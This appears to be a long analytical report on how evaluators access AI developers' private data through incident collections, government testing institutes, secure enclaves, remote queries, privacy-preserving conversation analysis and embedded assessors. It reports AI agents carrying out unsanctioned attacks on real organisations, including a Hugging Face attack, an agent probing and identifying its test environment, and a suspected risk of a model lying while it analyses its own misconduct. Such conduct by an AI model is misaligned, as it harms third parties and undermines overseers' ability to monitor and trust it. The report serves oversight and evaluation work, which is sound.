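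A smaller problem is that Claude Opus 4.7 helps score the severity of the incidents, seven of which involve Opus 4.7. METR sorts incidents into four tiers of overreach and four of deception, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. A grader from another developer could check whether using Opus 4.7 affects the scores.

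METR notes that no agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This offers limited reassurance because the collection includes only incidents that somebody caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe ones. Monitoring also helps only if it is in use and somebody acts on it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

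The collection is still good evidence that such incidents happen with more than one developer's models. To make reporting more even, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the proposal would let these researchers run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The companies would also need a shared definition of an incident.

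### Government institutes as central analysts

Government institutes can avoid much of this reporting bias by running the same tests on every developer's models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws mainly on AISI's own tests of more than 30 systems over two years. Until the report came out on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

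AISI used data from many systems to measure how quickly models were improving. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

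AISI says the report illustrates trends and is not meant to compare models or developers. Many of its charts show only the best score any model had achieved by each date. If the leading model scores 60% and a rival then releases one that scores 40%, the line doesn't move. These charts are useful for following the most capable models, but they make it hard to spot a developer whose safeguards have become worse. AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

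AISI does discuss individual models elsewhere. One post listed on its *Blog* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Aggregating results was therefore a choice AISI made for this report, not a rule for all its work. METR attributes some of its caution to its relationships with companies, but AISI does not give that reason for leaving out comparisons.

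AISI runs the tests itself, but its method can still have errors. It acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It later found that raising the limit on how much computing power agents may use changes both their measured ability and the field's apparent rate of progress. The report also became outdated quickly. By May 2026, AISI said cyber task lengths were doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

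CAISI is a similar testing body in the United States. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

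Secrecy can improve CAISI's tests. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure dangerous abilities that the public version's safeguards would block. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and a task force of specialists from across government gives CAISI feedback. But results that depend more on classified material are harder for anyone outside government to check.

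Secrecy also makes it easier for a government to stop publication entirely. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had ordered CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements and to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally. It had previously published comparisons of models' performance, the kind of information that METR and AISI left out of their combined reports.

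CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had also not released the text of its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August. The public therefore could not judge whether the tests were strict, though developers may know what they have agreed to.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official justified the move by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, says that staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office.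 Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Supporters say being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

These events show that a government institute can be financially independent of developers and still lose control of what it publishes. The reports about CAISSI rely heavily on anonymous officials, so the motives are uncertain, but no one disputes the lack of public assessments. In August, members of Congress asked why the assessments had stopped.

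Developers' participation is also voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and that bills to grant that standing had not passed. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. The exception is open-weight models, which an institute can download and test without the developer's help. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, this way.

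A legal power to demand models and records would prevent a developer from withdrawing quietly after a bad result. It could also reduce selection bias if every developer had to report the same kinds of incident. It would not stop a government from suppressing the findings, so the law would also need to protect the institute's director from dismissal over a result and require the institute to publish. The case for protecting the director is fairly strong. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director within days of his appointment, reportedly because of concerns about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

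### If the one analyst fails

When one body analyses data from several developers, a single leak or mistake there can affect all of them. Leaks are a realistic concern, since a security flaw at METR left some sensitive model output accessible in principle.

A body that tests dangerous models can also cause harm directly. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. In an earlier experiment, an agent in one of AISI's closed test environments identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research activity. A central analyst must therefore protect its data from the models it tests as well as from outside attackers.

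Analysts have mainly responded to these security problems by improving their defences and publishing what went wrong. METR did both after its two incidents, and on 1 October AISI described its security changes and the work that remained. These steps are reasonable, but they don't help the developers whose data were already exposed. A central analyst can limit the damage from a breach by keeping each developer's data on a separate system.

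A second analyst gives better protection against mistakes and unpublished findings. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024. In July 2026, AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on its blog, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. AISI also continued to publish its own findings on American models. It could not replace all of CAISI's missing work, but the public would have known less without AISI's publications.

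METR's courtesy draft gave the four companies a chance to correct mistakes, but the companies had more reason to object to unfairly harsh claims than to unfairly generous ones. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result would be more likely to notice both kinds of error.

A second team could check an exercise like METR's without repeating the whole analysis, by examining the private evidence from one of the four companies, chosen at random after METR had finished. If METR had used a bad scoring rule throughout, the second team would have a good chance of finding it in any company's data. It would find an error confined to one company at most a quarter of the time, so it should also review any case that greatly affected the conclusion. The companies would have to agree to this in advance, because the one chosen might otherwise refuse.

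Finding that second team may be difficult. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Checking one company out of four would take roughly a quarter of the staff time of a full second assessment, so it is a more realistic demand while qualified people are scarce.

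## Analysing data that stay with their holder

METR could compare four companies because each gave it private information. Outsiders can also learn from data they never receive. They can send the data holder a query to run, run a secret test on a secret model inside a sealed computer, or have the developer's model read private conversations and report totals. The table shows who saw what in the main trials.

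| Trial | What the outsiders saw | What the data holder saw | What the outsiders took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query on training data | Mock data and a summary of the results | The query, the data and the full results | The holder ran the agreed query on the right data |
| Enclave test of a Gemini model | Their own prompts and the model's answers | Its own model | Some of Google's code, Google's checking service and the chip makers |
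| Anthropic Insights | Descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations | The questions, and each described group before release | Claude labelled the conversations correctly |

### Sending a query to the data

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of remote queries. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing private data, worked with the AI research group EleutherAI to test whether an outsider could search a model's training data for dangerous biology without reading the data. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK institute had supplied a private set with a lot of material on three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV.

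The query went through five steps:

1. The holder provides mock data, which have the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The analyst writes a query and tests it on the mock data.
3. The holder reviews the code and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The approved code runs on the real data, on the holder's computers.
5. The holder inspects the results and releases the agreed part.

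The query used TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives a document a high score if the search term is common in that document and rare elsewhere. In its simplest form, the score is f × log(N/n), where f is how often the term appears in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
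|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so this search missed about two-fifths of the relevant documents on the two viruses. OpenMined only wanted to know whether the data contained anything on each agent, and by that standard the search worked. But about nine in ten of the documents it flagged for RSV were irrelevant, so the same search might well give a "yes" for a dataset that contained nothing on the virus.

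OpenMined could calculate these figures only because it knew which documents were relevant. An analyst searching a real developer's training data would not know this, so OpenMined advises analysts to measure how well a query works on their own data before they send the query.

When the holder reviews the analyst's code, it also learns what the analyst is looking for, and it could then remove awkward documents or run a different query. OpenMined lists checking for this as work still to do. A developer could publish a hash of the dataset before seeing the query, which would expose any later change to the data. The hash would not prove that the developer had trained its model on that dataset.

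### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave lets two parties combine files that neither will show the other. The classic example involves two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. If an enclave runs the program, both need proof that it is running this program and no other. Attestation provides the proof:

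1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory. The company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The chip signs the full set of hashes.
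4. Each party supplies a new random number, which the signed report must include. This stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and uploads its files only if they all match.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the software. To find out what the software does, somebody has to inspect the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash.

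*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial in 2024 by OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. To avoid risking either side's secrets, they used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's test. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files, computing and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or about 4%.

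The trial covered only a simple benchmark, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. Both limits would matter if the secrets were real.

Google DeepMind and its partners ran the first tests with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them in August. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the same model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

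*Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), explains the procedure. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their files and code, and approve each other's code. The enclave then runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so they had the full text of their own test, which an analyst using a remote query wouldn't get. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. If AVERI reported a dangerous answer, Google DeepMind could not examine it unless AVERI shared the transcript.

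Approving code is difficult when the code is secret, because a developer could hide a line that copies the test questions to its own servers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include functions that add or multiply numbers, but not functions that send data over a network.

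This safeguard did not fully work for Gemini. Google would have had to rewrite its code to use only open-source functions, which the team considered too much engineering for this project. Some of the code therefore went uninspected, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. However, the operating system's source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

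These gaps matter because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave in these tests. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, provided that company and the chip maker do not collude. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google cannot see the test prompts is therefore too strong. The tests did make it much harder for the prompts to reach Google's training data by accident, which may be a more common problem than deliberate cheating. An evaluator could get better protection by using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, but Google would then have to put its weights on a rival's computers.

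The technical report includes no scores, so it does not show whether Gemini did worse on the secret prompts than on public ones. It also doesn't report how much money or staff time the evaluation took. It cites a slowdown of less than 5%, but the figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review.

A review of another sealed Google system gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to check the software properly. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, excluding the underlying hardware platform. Evaluators could share the cost of a review like this, but they would need to repeat parts of it when the software changed.

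Larger models will be harder to test this way. The machine used for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a single NVIDIA H100 chip, whereas the biggest models need clusters of chips. In the 2024 paper, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model. Attackers have also used processor flaws to get around enclaves, so attestation should check that the chip has up-to-date security fixes.

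The US government is also interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March that covers evaluations in which the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security.

### Having the developer's model read private conversations

Tests show what a model does in situations evaluators thought of. To learn what happens in ordinary use, researchers need users' conversations, which are too private to hand over. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied such conversations without reading them. They used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool Anthropic built for its own research.

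A researcher writes questions, such as "What task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The tool tallies multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers. Claude writes a name and description for each group, and the tool removes or merges groups with too few users or conversations. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the numbers.

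The three participating teams were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used conversations from the Claude.ai website, while METR used sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The samples left out business customers, so METR's results may not apply to professional teams. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the analysis.

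The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that its staff helped the teams phrase their questions and that its lawyers checked the final versions. Staff read every group description before releasing it. In each study, they edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the researchers why each time. Descriptions of misuse mostly stayed in, but staff removed details of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

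Anthropic also asked for corrections to the teams' descriptions of the tool, but says the conclusions are entirely the researchers' own. These terms are much better than those METR had in its earlier evaluations for OpenAI. But "accuracy" and "confidential information" are broad categories, and Anthropic made the final decision about which outputs to release. The public can at least examine the outputs, because Anthropic published exactly what the teams received.

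The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results linked Claude's warmth with positive feelings in users, and METR's early results suggested that newer models save more time. Only the Stanford team had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the pilot.

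### How far to trust the model's labels

All these findings depend on Claude's reading of the conversations, and nobody read the originals to check it. Anthropic and the teams checked the labels indirectly. Before analysing the Claude conversations, the teams tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. They found some badly worded questions this way. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that had worked well there gave misleading results on the Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

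METR's study relied on Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI. METR compared guesses of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found an encouraging correlation. But guesses that were all twice the true times would still correlate perfectly with them. METR would then overstate the time saved, though comparisons between models could still hold.

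In separate research on Claude Code, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of each session. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or changing code. Automatic records can't confirm that a user was frustrated or that Claude was too flattering.

The original paper on the tool, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, reported high accuracy. When Anthropic checked the groupings by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. But the check covered only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the result for questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, and most of what the Oxford team studied falls into those two categories.

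Claude also tends to exaggerate problems. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, so they need to offer "nothing notable" as an answer. Claude is instructed to lean towards naming harms clearly when it describes groups, but it often overstates them. It may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", for example. Running the tool again on the same data also changes the groups. Anthropic therefore recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and free-text groups for understanding what each category contains.

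Anthropic's own researchers handle these problems by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not do this on the real data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The pilot was already slow. Work with the teams began in February, and they had about 60 days after receiving their results to produce a first write-up.

### How two harmless totals can expose one record

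Totals can reveal private information even if no single total does. Suppose a developer lets researchers count users but refuses to release any count below 20. Someone asks two questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many users discussed bankruptcy in May? | 240 |
| How many users outside one particular village discussed bankruptcy in May? | 239 |

Both answers are far above the minimum, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one user in the village discussed bankruptcy. If only one person there uses the model, the neighbours know who it was.

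A minimum group size prevents this only if it also applies to groups that people can work out by subtraction. The developer should refuse the second question because the group it leaves out has only one member. To apply this rule consistently, the developer has to compare every new question with those it has already answered, including questions from other researchers who might share their results.

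The same problem can arise within a single table. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the tool hides the "high" category, readers can tell that it contains one conversation. Anthropic accepts such leaks unless they reveal something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. A stricter developer could merge "medium" and "high".

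Another solution is to add a random number, or noise, to each answer. A common choice is noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The developer might answer 243 and 238, or 237 and 241. The difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 4, so an evaluator can infer little from it about whether the true difference is zero or one.

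The noise also gives an exact guarantee, called differential privacy. The villager's record affects only the first answer, and it can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A neighbour who began 50% sure that the villager had discussed bankruptcy could end up at most 62% sure. But someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers could cut the noise to a tenth. The developer therefore has to limit the number of questions or give the same noisy answer each time.

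Both protections make rare behaviour harder to find. A count of three would be off by three or more about 22% of the time with this amount of noise. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 would appear about five times, and any minimum above five would hide it.

Anthropic's pilot had other defences against subtraction. Each study used its own random sample, so subtracting one study's totals from another's would reveal little. Researchers also couldn't run queries themselves. To test these protections, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the planned release, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They failed to identify any user but linked one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which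 will improve privacy but hide more rare cases.

### What drug regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medicines already on sale through its Sentinel system, which sends common queries to separate data holders. Sentinel began as a pilot in 2009 and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers but convert them into a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes strokes, for example, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to the organisations that hold suitable records. Each organisation runs the program, checks the output and returns mostly totals, which the centre combines.

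The common format takes a lot of work to maintain, but it saves people from having to agree on what each field means every time they ask a new question. AI developers could do the same with records of their test runs if they first agreed on a format.

Sentinel can also follow up individual cases. Diagnosis codes in insurance records are sometimes wrong, so for some studies the data holders retrieve the medical records of possible cases for specialists to review. Researchers did this in studying whether a rotavirus vaccine caused a rare bowel obstruction in infants, and found a small increase in risk after the first dose.

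The insurers that hold Sentinel's data don't make the drugs, so they have much less reason to hide a problem than AI developers do. The law also lets the FDA order a manufacturer to carry out a study if the agency finds that Sentinel and its other safety reports cannot answer a serious question about a drug. A regulator with similar powers over AI could begin with remote queries and demand transcripts when the totals were not enough.

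### Following up a transcript that analysts cannot see

The main objection to these methods is that analysts who see only totals cannot open a transcript that looks odd. They may also never learn that it exists, because they find only what they think to search for. Few would have thought to search for the file path that gave away the AgentHarm test, for example. Bucknall and colleagues accept a version of this point for training data, saying that checking whether a dataset contains a particular item can help to find copyright violations but is probably not enough for a thorough search for harmful content.

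The objection is weakest for enclave tests, where evaluators can receive the full answers to their own questions. It's stronger for remote queries, though the holder can release a few records for closer reading, as OpenMined suggests. The approved query should pick those records at random, so that the holder can't leave out the worst ones. The holder could still redact them, but it would have to do so openly.

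A model that reads every conversation can also find things that a keyword search would miss, and free-text questions let it describe behaviour that the researcher did not expect. This can reveal patterns that many conversations share, but not a single alarming transcript, because the minimum group size excludes it.

Another reply is that outsiders would otherwise get nothing. Anthropic could not reasonably give three research teams 250,000 people's private conversations, and the alternative was a public dataset that represents its users poorly. This argument is convincing for users' conversations but much less so for a developer's own safety tests, which usually contain no private user data. METR and other evaluators have read raw transcripts from unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, so developers can't claim that totals are the most they can safely share.

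Bucknall and colleagues argue for mutual privacy because evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Evaluators therefore also have a reason to keep the two sides' data apart. Remote queries protect only the developer, which reads and approves all the evaluator's code. Some cryptographic proposals let an auditor verify facts about a hidden model, but even these assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

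By this standard, only the enclave tests come close to mutual privacy. Anthropic's staff knew the outside teams' questions and helped write them. That probably did little harm in a study of how people use Claude, but it could ruin an investigation into whether a developer was hiding something. The argument also only partly answers the objection about odd transcripts. An evaluator might accept limits on what it sees in return for a secret test, but an evaluator searching a developer's existing records often has little to keep secret except the question.

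Some critics would prefer evaluators to be more open, so that the public can judge the quality of their work. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling but think that an accreditation body could check evaluators without publishing their tests. They would also allow more openness in less sensitive fields. This seems reasonable, provided that the accreditors examine actual evaluations and not only the evaluators' procedures.

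Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what that side needs to know. Software could do part of this job. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model inside an enclave on several parties' private data, and reports negligible leakage in three applications. Several developers could use such a system to search their transcripts for a shared problem without showing the transcripts to one another. But the model could mislabel transcripts, as Claude can, and nobody outside the enclave could see the mistake.

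A human intermediary could read the flagged transcripts and follow up on anything strange. But developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same person or organisation. For a developer's own test runs, a simpler option is to let a few outside evaluators read the transcripts at its offices, with almost the same access as an employee.

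## Placing outside analysts inside the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators on different terms. Anthropic gave METR broad access to its internal systems, while OpenAI split the work among four organisations and agreed a separate task with each.

On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In a paper for GovAI, an AI policy research group, Charnock and colleagues argue that AI needs it too, in the form of embedded assessments. Some risks depend on a developer's live systems and working habits, which outsiders can't judge properly from files or through an API. METR had already tried the approach three times. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and METR published the results in March. That summer, METR and Redwood Research did a similar test at OpenAI and investigated the attack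 on Hugging Face.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights, plus access close to an employee's.

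METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six embedded staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic invited METR and, unlike a bank, can ask its inspectors to leave.

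SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's announcement of 16 November and some of the assessors' own statements:

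- Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
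- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. A follow-up in early 2027 would also cover how the results affect decisions to release models.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

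Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and the other three may have agreed to different ones.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | One topic per assessor |
| People and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Data | Systems open to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and records selected for each task |
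| Closed to evaluators | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages. Apollo: also material OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: approved staff. It must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, and no veto over findings | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
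| Disagreements | METR may contest a redaction publicly | Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The arrangements differ mainly in who decides what to investigate. At Anthropic, METR can follow up on something that nobody mentioned when the work began. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

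OpenAI's approach has some advantages. A narrow claim is easier to test than a general question about risk, and Apollo could find any of its four claims false. Using four organisations also brings in different methods. But because each studies a different topic, they will seldom be able to catch one another's mistakes.

### When employees talk to evaluators

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

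OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things the assessors have learned informally.

These statements strongly affect what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's claim.

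The rule is partly justified, because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes it easier to hold the company responsible if the information is false. But OpenAI learns from a request for attestation what somebody has said, and if the list of approved contacts is short, managers may be able to guess who said it. The rule works least well for things that leave no record, such as informal pressure to skip a test, because Apollo would struggle to confirm them independently. METR's proposed conditions for embedded work, published on 14 October, include private interviews with staff.

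Employees are also unlikely to speak freely if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In the weeks before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees. The company told CNBC that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with external assessors.

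According to thezvi, all three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. They later criticised the November terms for making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, evaluators were still negotiating small improvements in access, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised them "employee-like access".

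Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, because the evidence is private. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while telling evaluators something useful. Either way, employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written permission to discuss specific subjects with the assessors, much as Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR.

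### What three people could analyse in six days

The investigation of OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how much work embedded analysts can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the data and how they were analysed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor.

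OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. In their first report, the team questioned how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so they returned on 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The team had also thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the team would have relied on poorer data and probably kept this mistake.

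By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Three people dividing the transcripts equally over six days would each have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI provided free credits for the reading and the team's experiments, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

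Greenblatt wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Wijk's main complaint, reported in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, was that the AI was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. This bias is worse than random error because it would tend to make the misbehaviour look more innocent than it was, and having the AI read more transcripts in the same way would not correct it.

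The team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught a lie, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI agents that helped him, though he thinks future investigators probably will have one. Using another company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could have provided a second reading without sharing the data with a competitor, though it might have been less capable.

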